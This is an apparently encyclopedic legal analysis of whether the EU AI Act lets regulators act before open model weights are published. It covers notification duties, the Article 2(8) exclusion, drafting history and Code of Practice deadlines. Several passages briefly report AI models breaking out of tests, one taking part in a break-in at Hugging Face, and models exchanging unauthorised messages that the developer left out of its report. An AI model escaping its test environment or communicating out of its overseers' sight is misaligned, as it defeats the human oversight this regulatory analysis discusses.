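# Whether the EU AI Act lets a regulator intervene before open weights are published

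## Open weights and the parts of the AI Act that apply to them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and underlie many of those products. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish them as files that anyone can download. The Act does not require developers to get a public authority's approval before publishing a model, though some of its duties and powers may apply before then. The timing matters more for published files because nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

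### What publication hands over

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the model repeatedly makes predictions, such as which word comes next in a text, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The finished weights contain what the model has learned. The program that runs them is short by comparison and often already public. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

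Open weights are weights that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Publishing the weights is called releasing the model. A developer offers hosted access when it keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, and can pass on copies. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. A firm might use it to make a model better at tax law, but it can also remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, because that habit is stored in the weights. Filters that scan requests and answers are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. The European Commission's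 *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, acknowledges that open release may bring large benefits, including safety research, and that users can more easily get round or remove a model's safeguards afterwards.

With hosted access, the developer can close an abusive account, tighten a filter, replace the model or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once because they all use the same copy. When EU legislators banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent in 2026, they also distinguished between systems by how they are distributed. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces their reasons. Providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface might track and report misuse, while the corrections the law expects of any provider, including one that makes an open-source release,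 depend on how it distributed the system.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can delete them from its own site and ask others to do the same, but it cannot remove or update copies on private drives. Changing the licence restrains only people who choose to comply with it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, without intending to publish them. Somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later, and they continued to circulate after Meta asked websites to take them down.

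### Two levels of duty

The Act puts its duties on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. As a working test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

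Every provider of such a model must meet the four duties in *Article 53*, which the European Commission publishes in consolidated form on its AI Act Service Desk. The provider must draw up technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

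Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must license the model so that others can access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the provider may not charge for the model. Under Recital 102 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX GmbH, a licence still counts as open if it requires users to credit the original provider or to keep comparable terms when they pass the model on. A developer that publishes its weights but forbids others to distribute altered copies does not meet the Act's definition of open source, so it does not get the exemptions.

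The rationale for the exemption is that openness already provides much of the transparency that documentation is meant to provide. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and cooperate with the authorities. None of these duties requires the provider to find out whether its model could help somebody build a weapon.

That requirement belongs to the second level of duties, which applies to models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model that acts autonomously. Article 51, reproduced in consolidated form in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the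 figure in the Commission's working test. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk.

Article 55 then adds four duties to those of Article 53. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
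- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The last sentence of Article 53(2) withdraws the open-source exemption from models with systemic risk, so their providers must supply the full documentation and meet every obligation in Article 55, whatever the licence. Recital 112, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, says that early notice to the AI Office is especially important when a provider plans an open-source release, because the measures needed to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out afterwards. The Commission inferred in its questions and answers that providers of these models "may need to" deal with systemic risks before release. That wording seems cautious,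 since a provider can do little to mitigate the risks of a model once it no longer controls the weights.

### A law without a licence

The provider does all of this work itself, including testing the model, writing up the results and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can follow the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 or show the Commission that other means are adequate, but neither route results in a permit.

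A company needs an authorisation before it can sell a new medicine in the EU. On the EU-wide route, it submits its trial results to the European Medicines Agency, the agency's experts assess them, and the Commission grants or refuses the authorisation. Even a safe medicine stays off the market if the authorities do not act. The AI Act requires no such authorisation for general-purpose models. A provider that has met its duties may publish at any time, without waiting for the AI Office to act.

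Elsewhere, the Act does require prior checks. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the recitals of the 2026 amendments mention outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. For the other uses, which include education and policing, the provider does the assessment itself.

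Those amendments, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also added Article 75(1e) (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database), which makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they reach the market and for verifying that they may be sold there. It applies to systems that need an outside assessment and that a company has either built on its own general-purpose model or integrated into a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments. This power looks narrow because, for systems that a company builds on its own model, Article 75 excludes those tied to regulated products such as medical devices, which leaves mostly biometric systems. Oddly, the AI Office will have a say before such a company sells a face recognition product but no equivalent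 say before it publishes the underlying model.

For models, the Act relies on supervision instead. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the AI Office's powers to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, impose fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its site WSGR Data Advisor, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Recall, a remedy from product law, suits a physical product or a hosted model better than a file with a hundred thousand copies.

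### When the duties and powers began

Providers of general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applied the model duties in Chapter V early but delayed Article 101, on fines for model providers. The powers of supervision are in Chapter IX, which was not among the parts applied early and so followed the general date of 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the Commission promised to treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment at once. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the end of that period.

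Under Article 111(3), providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If such a model has open weights, they will have been in circulation for years by that deadline, and a risk assessment done that late can do little about them.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers did, and is best known for postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Regulation rewrote Article 111(2) and added a fourth paragraph to that article, but did not change the third, which covers older models. In Article 113 it replaced points (a) and (c) and added a point (d), but did not change point (b), which contains the date for Chapter V. *EU AI Act amendments enter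 into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, also concludes that the Regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

### From plan to published file

The Act's dates determine which models it covers, but not how early in a model's life the duties begin. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, but the Commission, in its questions and answers, lists several duties that it says explicitly or implicitly concern the development phase. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training.

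The preamble contains similar hints. *Recital 114* (European Commission) calls for model evaluations, in particular before a model is first placed on the market, and *Recital 115* (Mishcon de Reya) extends cybersecurity protection, "if appropriate", throughout the model's lifecycle. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

| Stage | Provision said to apply | What the provider would have to do | Ground for doubt |
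|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Article 52(1) | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations | No model exists yet, let alone one on the market |
| Training | Articles 53(1)(a), 55(1)(b) and 55(1)(d) | Document the training, deal with risks that stem from development, protect the weights from theft | Article 2(8) excludes development activity |
| Testing | Article 55(1)(a), with Recital 114 | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests | Article 2(8) excludes testing too, and a recital does not bind |
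| Hosted access | Articles 53 and 55 in full | Meet all duties, including incident reports | Little, once the provider commercially offers access in the EU |
| Release | Articles 53 and 55 in full; the exemption in Article 53(2) only without systemic risk | Meet all duties that the exemption leaves in place | Little about the law, much about what a provider can still correct |

The order of the last two stages can matter a good deal. The Commission treats both hosted access and downloads as placing a model on the market, so if a company sells access to a model in March and publishes the weights in June, the model has been on the market since March. If the company publishes the weights on the first day, both stages happen at once, and any earlier intervention has to be based on the first three rows.

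People draw three different conclusions from these rows. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, takes the narrowest view, that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and so does not cover a model still in development. The opposing view, based mainly on the Commission's questions and answers, is that some duties already bind a provider while it trains a model it intends to market. Sceptics about enforcement hold that the answer hardly matters, because a provider can publish a file faster than the Commission can act and no order will retrieve the copies.

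## The view that the AI Act begins only when a model reaches the market

Suppose a company in Lyon finishes training a language model in March and plans to publish the weights on 1 June. The training used 3 × 10^25 operations, which puts the model above the threshold for systemic risk. In April, the company's staff are testing the model on its own servers, and nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights. On the narrowest reading of the AI Act, the company has no duties under Chapter V at that point, so the AI Office has nothing to enforce against it.

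### The text, clause by clause

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the clauses behind this reading, as they have stood since July 2026. Articles 53 and 55 impose duties on providers, and Article 3(3) defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market, and Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The company will first supply the model when it uploads the weights on 1 June, so in April it is a developer but not yet a provider.

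The English wording of Article 3(3) is slightly ambiguous. It defines a provider as a body that "develops" a model "or that has" one "developed and places it on the market". Someone could read "and places it on the market" as applying only to companies that commission a model from others, which would make the Lyon company a provider as soon as it started developing. The German version rules this out, because its verb for placing on the market clearly applies to both kinds of company. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority.

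Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its range of abilities, but makes an exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The company is using its weights for development in April, so on this reading they are not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable they are. Passing 10^25 training operations makes no difference, because only a general-purpose AI model can be a systemic-risk model.

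Under Article 2(8), the Regulation "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. This exclusion would cover the company's adversarial tests in April. It would arguably also stop the Commission from using its supervisory powers to ask about them, since those powers are in the same Regulation. Other EU law, including data protection and copyright law, still applies to these activities.

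Any one of these clauses would be enough to free the company from the duties. If the company is not a provider under Article 3(3), nobody owes them. If the weights are not a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63), there is no model for the duties to apply to. If Article 2(8) excludes testing, the Act does not govern the company's tests. Anyone who thinks that the duties bind the company in April therefore needs an answer to all three clauses.

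The opening articles also support this view. Article 1(2) lists rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 2(1)(a) makes the same distinction in listing whom the Act covers. Putting into service includes a company's first use of its own system, so the legislators had a term for use without sale and chose to apply it only to systems.

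### Who sets out this reading

Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) collects the objections to applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally. He wrote the memorandum at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. One objection is based on the difference in wording between models and systems. Another is based on the sentence in the preamble that most directly supports the narrow reading, Recital 97's statement that the duties of model providers "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

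Pistillo rejects the conclusion for most internal use, on grounds that belong to the opposing view. But he concedes much to the narrow reading of Article 2(8). He thinks the article covers the time before any deployment, internal or external, and that research and development in that period does not by itself trigger the Act. So although he argues for wide coverage, he seems to accept that much of what the Lyon company does in April is exempt.

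The lawyer Zhang Ying combines the definitions in much the same way in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come before the law"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Zhang's example is a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and that took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in the summer of 2026. Zhang concludes that the duties on documentation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity all apply only once a model is on the market, but acknowledges that whether they cover earlier testing is open to interpretation.

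Zhang sets out this reading but does not approve of it, calling it a structural gap that arose because legislators pictured a model as a finished product that a company builds and then sells. Developers now make most new models by training existing ones further, so a model still in development may already have all the abilities of a mature one. The argument applies well to open weights, because publishing them changes who can run the model but not what it can do.

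Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied after the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of tests. The narrow reading is strongest in these cases because neither company was about to publish weights. A company that has scheduled publication has a weaker claim that its model is merely a research object.

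### Where the exclusion might end

Even if the narrow reading is correct, nobody has yet defined the exempt activities precisely, as Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, notes. Those activities might include only early experiments and design, or also the main training run and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

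The clauses also differ in scope. Article 2(8) exempts activities, while Article 3(63) excludes certain models from the definition because of how they are being used. Suppose the Lyon company finishes its tests on 10 May and leaves the weights untouched until June. During those three weeks nobody is researching, testing or developing the model, so both exclusions become harder to invoke. The company would have to rely mainly on Article 3(3), under which it is still not a provider.

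Article 2(8) also has its own exception, which keeps testing in real-world conditions inside the Act. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The exception therefore does not reach a model that escapes from a test environment, because an escape is not a trial for an intended purpose. It would cover a hospital whose staff try out a diagnostic assistant built on unpublished weights. But Article 3(57) provides that a properly conducted trial does not count as placing the system on the market, so the exception does little to bring forward the duties in Chapter V.

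On the narrow reading, some publications might never trigger the Act's duties for model providers, because Article 3(10) requires a commercial activity. The Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Pistillo cites, describes this as supply in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can meet that test, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply the product and what they intend. A company that gives away weights to attract customers would almost certainly meet it. A university group that publishes a model once, with no connection to a business, might not, and the duties would then never begin, however many times the model was downloaded.

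Legislators recently drew a similar line elsewhere in the Act. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the new ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent. According to the recital, providers may develop the technical ability to generate images, and the ban applies to them only when they place such systems on the market or put them into service. This supports the view only modestly, because the recital concerns one ban on AI systems and does not interpret Chapter V. But it suggests that legislators still saw market entry as a natural point for a provider's obligations to start.

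### What the negotiators proposed in 2023

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament proposed different rules for general-purpose AI. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that its presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November 2023, describes both positions. The Council wanted a new Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems that might end up in high-risk uses. It would have regulated them from conception to use, with the Commission settling the details later. Parliament wanted to put the requirements directly into the law, in a new Article 28b on foundation models, a common name at the time for large models that others build on.

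Parliament's June 2023 text would have required providers to comply before making a foundation model available, and it expressly included models under open-source licences. Providers would have checked their own compliance and registered the model in an EU database, without needing an authority's approval before release.

The presidency's compromise combined elements of both institutions' positions. The presidency described the text as containing "only very limited obligations", which providers could meet through codes of practice. The compromise would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate the model, a duty that the final Act keeps only for systemic-risk models. It set the training threshold for high-impact capabilities at 10^26 operations, ten times the final figure. It had no approval step. The note doesn't mention one in either institution's position, so it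 gives no reasons for rejecting one.

The dispute that month was over whether the law should impose any duties on model developers. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that favoured codes of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first, arguing that the risks lie in how people apply the technology rather than in the technology itself. France was home to Mistral AI, a young company that had published open weights that autumn. A licence had little chance of being adopted when three of the largest member states opposed even binding duties for models.

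In the note, the presidency asked governments whether they could accept exempting open-source models without systemic risk from all the Act's requirements. The final law gave their developers a narrower exemption, mainly from the documentation duties. The developers' interests clearly affected which duties apply to them, but the note offers no evidence that those interests decided whether the Act would require prior approval.

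Several phrases changed between the compromise and the final Act, and the changes bear on when the law begins.

| Subject | Compromise of November 2023 | Final Act | Reading that the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a general-purpose model | Research, development and prototyping activities before release "are not covered" | Excludes the models used for such activities before market entry | The Act begins at the market |
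| Risks to assess and mitigate | Those from placing on the market, putting into service or use | Those from development, placing on the market or use | Some duties begin earlier |
| Notification | Within two weeks after the model meets the condition | Also when the provider learns that it will meet the condition | Some duties begin earlier |
| Commission tests of models | "Ex-post evaluations" | "Evaluations" | Some powers may begin earlier |

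The drafting history therefore supports the narrow reading less than the compromise alone would suggest. In November 2023 the negotiators had a text that fitted that reading well, but they then added risks from development to those that providers must assess, and dropped the word that tied the Commission's tests to the period after release. The new definition, however, supports the narrow reading, because it removes the model itself from the law's reach as well as the work on it. None of these changes settles the matter. For example, a duty to assess risks from development could still begin on the day of publication.

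### Whether leaving out prior approval was wise

Licensing requires a standard, and in 2023 there was no agreed standard for general-purpose models. A medicines regulator can judge whether a drug does more good than harm for patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no particular use, and the tests for dangerous abilities were new and changing quickly. The compromise text defined systemic-risk models partly by the fact that their outputs "may not be known and understood" at release, so an authority would have had to approve something it could not measure. It would also have needed staff, and the AI Office did not yet exist. The Council of the European Union note describes the office as still to be set up, and says it would be the first body in the world with power to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

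Open developers also object that an approval procedure takes time and money whether or not the applicant earns anything from the model, and many people who publish weights earn nothing. Others then modify those weights and publish the results, often within days. Requiring approval for every altered version would stop much of this work, but if only the original needed approval, anyone could get around the requirement by fine-tuning the approved model and publishing the altered copy.

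Much of that objection no longer applies if the approval step covers only systemic-risk models. A developer that can afford to train such a model can also afford an assessment, and the volunteers and university groups would fall far below the threshold. Altered versions would still be a problem, as they would under any rule that applies to the original developer.

The main argument for prior approval is that wrongly publishing a dangerous model does more harm than wrongly delaying a harmless one. A two-month delay deprives the public of two months of the model's benefits, but nobody can reverse the publication of open weights. Supervision after market entry relies on correcting providers as early use reveals problems, which works for hosted access but not for open weights.

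In the Huxiu commentary, Zhang gives another reason to distrust self-assessment. Outside investigators, Zhang writes, found that OpenAI's staff had noticed models exchanging unauthorised messages in May 2026 and let training continue, and the company left this out of its own report in August. If this account is right, a regulator that relies on a developer's own description will sometimes miss the most important facts. An approval procedure would have the same problem unless the authority ran its own tests.

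Zhang expects legislators to develop the idea of a quasi-provider, a developer with duties during training and testing, such as isolating test networks and reporting security incidents, but does not ask for a licence. Some American states have moved partway towards this. According to Zhang, a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 names development itself as a trigger for regulation, but its main disclosure duties, like California's, still begin when a company deploys a model. Pistillo notes that California also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

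These laws also help interpret the EU Act, because they show that a legislature can impose duties before release without requiring permission to publish. The AI Act's lack of a licensing requirement is therefore poor evidence that none of its duties apply before release. Not requiring approval seems the right policy for the great majority of open models. For the few above the systemic-risk threshold, the case against requiring approval depends heavily on how good the tests were in 2023, and it weakens as they improve.

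### Duties that would start too late

The main difficulty for the narrow reading is that several duties seem to require work that is no longer possible once a model is on the market. The copyright policy, for example, must cover works whose owners have opted out of data mining. If the Lyon company adopts its policy on 1 June, it cannot change what it collected the previous autumn. The company must also document a training process that ended in March. Adversarial tests that start after the upload may reveal a dangerous ability too late for the company to remove it.

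Defenders of this view have a good reply to most of these objections. They argue that the Act's duties are conditions a provider must meet from the day it releases a model. Similarly, an owner whose restaurant must have fire exits when it opens has to build them beforehand, though the owner breaks no rule while the premises are empty. A company that uploads weights without the required test results, safeguards and documents is in breach immediately and risks a fine. That risk gives it a reason to prepare before release, even though the duties do not yet apply.

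The reply keeps the duties from being pointless, but it leaves a problem that mainly affects open weights. If the AI Office learned in May that the company had run no tests, it would have to wait for the breach to happen. Waiting does limited damage with a hosted model, but with open weights the AI Office would lose its only chance to have a correction reach every copy. On this reading, it would hardly matter whether the Commission could issue an urgent order, known as an interim measure, because there would be no breach to base it on until the company had published the weights.

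The reply fails for the duty to protect the model against cyberattack. If that duty begins with publication, the company must start guarding the weights on the day it makes them public. It might still have to prevent tampering with the official download, but the weights could no longer be stolen in any meaningful sense. If thieves had taken the weights in April, the company would have had no duty under the AI Act to protect them at the time. The duty would still protect hosted models, whose weights stay secret after launch, but it would do almost nothing for models whose early theft would have the same result as their planned release.

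The notification rule also fits poorly with the narrow reading, because a provider must notify once it learns that a model *will* meet the systemic-risk condition, which can happen before training ends. When a provision allows several readings, the EU's Court of Justice tends to prefer one that serves the provision's purpose. This approach favours reading the Act as imposing some duties before release, but the Court cannot use a provision's purpose to override clear words, and Article 2(8) is fairly clear about testing and development.

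Signatories of the Code of Practice have accepted more than the narrow reading requires. Pistillo points out that they commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market, and to continuing development only if they judge those risks acceptable. He separates these commitments from the question of internal use because they concern models that the Act will cover anyway. A voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a regulation, so a company that has not signed can still rely on the text of Article 2(8). But it would have to explain why the Act requires providers to address risks that stem from development if that obligation begins only when development is over.

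## The view that the Act reaches a model during training

On the opposing view, the Lyon company's first duty arose before it had trained anything. In December, its engineers settled on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations and reserved the chips for it, so they knew that the model would pass the threshold for systemic risk. The company then had two weeks to notify the Commission. Further duties followed while it trained and tested the model, months before the upload on 1 June. The Commission is the main proponent of this view. Even on its account, the company has to do work and hand over information, but it does not have to wait for an official's reply before releasing the weights.

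### Notice before training ends

The strongest support for this view is the notification duty. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". A provider can learn that a model *will* meet the condition only before the model meets it, which for a new model means during training or earlier.

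Defenders of the narrow reading could reply that the future tense also fits a model already on sale. A company that sells access to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations might decide to train it further, up to 2 × 10^25, and would then know that a marketed model will meet the condition. Recital 112 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes it hard to believe that the legislators had only this case in mind. It explains that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. It also says the notice is meant to help the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of these models, which the Office can do only before they are marketed. The recital's special concern for planned open-source releases would also make little sense if the notice came only after the weights were public.

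The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, before starting the large pre-training run, a provider should estimate how much computation the whole training will take. If the estimate passes 10^25 operations, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep checking during training. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so a company that expects 9 × 10^24 operations might end up at almost 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise tells providers to notify "when developing" such a model, and includes open-source models.

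An early draft of the Code of Practice would have had providers report these models two weeks before training began, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final Code drops that deadline and relies on the notification under Article 52(1).

Article 52(1) requires the notice to include the information that shows the model meets the condition, and the guidelines mention the amount of computation and how the provider estimated it. Neither requires the provider to state when it intends to release the model or whether it will publish the weights. The AI Office could therefore know for months that a company was training a very large model and still learn from the news that anyone could download it.

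The notice required by Article 52 also does not delay publication. If the Lyon company had a finished model, it could notify on a Monday and publish the weights on the Tuesday without breaching that article. Under EU merger control, by contrast, companies that notify a large merger generally may not complete it until the Commission has cleared it or its deadline for deciding has passed.

A provider can use the notification to argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission holds that making this argument does not suspend the provider's duties, and that planned or existing safeguards are not grounds for accepting the argument. That seems right for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. But the provider does not have to wait for the Commission's decision before publishing. If the provider never notifies the Commission, the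 Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider, but only if it learns of the model.

### Duties while the model is still changing

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run as the life of a single model, including any later training by the same provider. It expects the provider to comply with the systemic-risk duties from the moment the model meets the condition for systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

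If the Lyon company's run lasted 90 days at a steady rate, the model passed 10^25 operations after 30 days. On the Commission's account, Article 55 applied from that day, while the model's abilities were still changing every week. It is less clear whether the company had to assess risks during the first 30 days. The guidelines call for risk assessment throughout the lifecycle, which began on the first day, but the model had not yet met the condition that makes the assessment compulsory.

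How well this view fits the Act depends largely on Article 55(1). Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the original wording, in which point (a), on evaluation and adversarial testing, sets no date for either. Only Recital 114 addresses timing. The European Commission's text of the recital calls for evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

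The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that nobody can use a recital to give a provision a meaning clearly contrary to its wording. Within those limits, the Court regularly relies on recitals to interpret unclear provisions. Article 55(1)(a) does not specify timing, so reading it together with Recital 114 does not contradict it. That reading does conflict with Article 2(8), whose binding text excludes testing before market entry. If a court found that text clear, it would have to disregard the recital.

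Point (b) of Article 55(1) supports this view better because it is binding and names "the development" as a source of risk, though it does not set a date for the work either. In the memorandum on internal deployment, Pistillo nevertheless gives Article 55 as an example of an obligation that providers may have before public deployment, for models that the Act will cover anyway.

Article 54 also supports this view because, according to the European Commission's summary, it requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they place a model on the market. The Act therefore uses "provider" for a company that may not have marketed anything yet, and Chapter V contains at least one duty that a company must perform before release. But the article supports the opposing view too, because the legislators evidently knew how to write "before placing on the market" into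 a duty and did not write it into Article 55.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model is a harder obstacle for this view, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, narrows the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. Supporters of early duties could argue that the exclusion covers experimental models used as research tools, whereas the Lyon company is making a product. That argument is reasonable, but a company testing its product is still developing it. The guidelines quote the exclusion without explaining how it fits with a lifecycle that begins in training, which is probably the weakest point in the Commission's position.

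The case for duties that bind during training is therefore stronger for Article 52(1) than for the duty to test before release. Article 52(1) would lose most of its purpose if it did not bind during training, and a court would probably treat it as a specific rule that prevails over the general exclusion of development work. The duty to test before release rests on a recital and one binding phrase, and a court could rule either way. If that duty does apply, a company that has run no tests by May is already in breach, so the AI Office has something to investigate before the upload. But if the company has run its tests, it judges the results itself and can publish once it is satisfied.

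### What signatories of the Code hand over, and when

Companies that signed the Code of Practice have accepted specific dates. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for two main documents from providers of systemic-risk models. The first, a framework, describes how the company assesses and limits risk across its models and how much risk it will accept. The second, a Model Report, applies the framework to a particular model and includes the test results.

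| Document | When the provider must have it ready | When the AI Office must have access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Within four weeks of notifying under Article 52(1), and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market | Within five business days of the provider confirming the framework |
| Model Report | Before the model reaches the market | By the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the provider supplies an interim report |
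| Updated Model Report after a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model reaches the market | Within five business days of the provider confirming the update, with the same possible extension |

Both deadlines for confirming the framework apply, so the earlier one governs. If the Lyon company had signed the Code and notified in early January, it would have to confirm its framework by early February, well before the planned upload. The AI Office would then know the company's methods and its criteria for acceptable risk, but not yet how this model performed.

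That information comes in the Model Report, which the company may deliver on the day it publishes the weights, or about three weeks later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. If the company takes the extra time, it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any information about wider changes in systemic risk. The evaluation results, sample outputs and full description of the safeguards can wait for the full report. With open weights, people would then have been able to copy the model for about three weeks before the AI Office received the test results.

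The company decides whether to release the model throughout. Measure 4.2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (available online from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk) commits signatories to proceed only if they determine, by their own criteria, that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they do not, they must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again. A signatory's framework must also describe whether input from governments influences the decision, so a company could either give the AI Office a say or state that it gives none.

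Two other parts of the chapter concern open weights. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model and are robust enough against attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. One listed example is initially not making the weights available for download. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. If a developer plans to publish the weights, this duty only makes sense if it ends at publication, whereas the narrow reading would have it begin then.

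Signatories also report serious incidents throughout the model's lifecycle. If the Lyon company had signed and thieves copied its weights in April, it would have to send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of the theft. The AI Office might learn more about the model from that report than it had from the notification.

### Whether the Commission may ask about an unreleased model

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The article does not specify whether the model has to be on the market. Whether the Commission can use this power during training therefore depends on which duties already apply to the provider at that stage, because it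 can only assess compliance with duties that are in force.

The view is easiest to defend for notification. If a provider must notify the Commission about a model still in training, the Commission must be able to ask how much computation the company has planned, or nobody could enforce the duty. The same reasoning would allow questions in May about the Lyon company's adversarial tests, if Article 55 applies before release. Someone who takes the narrow reading would reject both questions, arguing that the Lyon company is not yet a provider and has no compliance to assess.

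A company that already has models on the market has weaker grounds to refuse the Commission's questions, because it is undoubtedly the provider of those models. The Commission could ask about an unreleased model when the answer bears on a released one. For example, both might come from the same pre-training run, in which case the Commission regards them as one model. Or both sets of weights might be stored on the same servers, so a security failure would expose both. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models on the market when they received the AI Office's questions in August 2026. A developer preparing its first release would have stronger grounds to object.

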